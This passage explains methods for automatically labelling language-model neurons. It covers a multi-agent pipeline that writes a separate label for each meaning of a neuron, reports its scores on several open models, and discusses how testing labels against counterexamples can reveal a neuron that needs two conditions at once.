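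Another problem is that one label has to cover everything a neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to write a separate label for each meaning. The first agent drafts a broad description from the top passages, keeping every plausible cue. The second splits the draft into single conditions, and the third groups similar conditions. The last agent rewrites each group's label over several rounds, using its earlier attempts and their scores.

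In the layers they tested, Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the scores in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of the Llama model, for example, the average rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Both versions in this comparison had already split the description into groups, so the gain came from rewriting, not splitting.

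Separate labels should help with a neuron like Bricken and colleagues' example, which fires on Korean text, citations and HTTP requests. They could be worse than a single label for a unit that needs two conditions at once. If the draft was "*mais* in interviews", the second agent might split it into "the word *mais*" and "interviews", and a reader would conclude that either one activates the unit. If the excerpts never included the heading, the draft probably wouldn't mention interviews, and rewriting would only improve the wording of the label for *mais*.

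Testing a label on new text is more promising. In 2023, OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples and then revising the label using their activations. For the French unit, GPT-4 might suggest *mais* in a novel and in a tax form. The activation would be 1 in both, so the revised label would at least have to reflect that the word alone isn't enough. The explainer would still need a lucky guess or an excerpt that includes the heading to find out what is missing.
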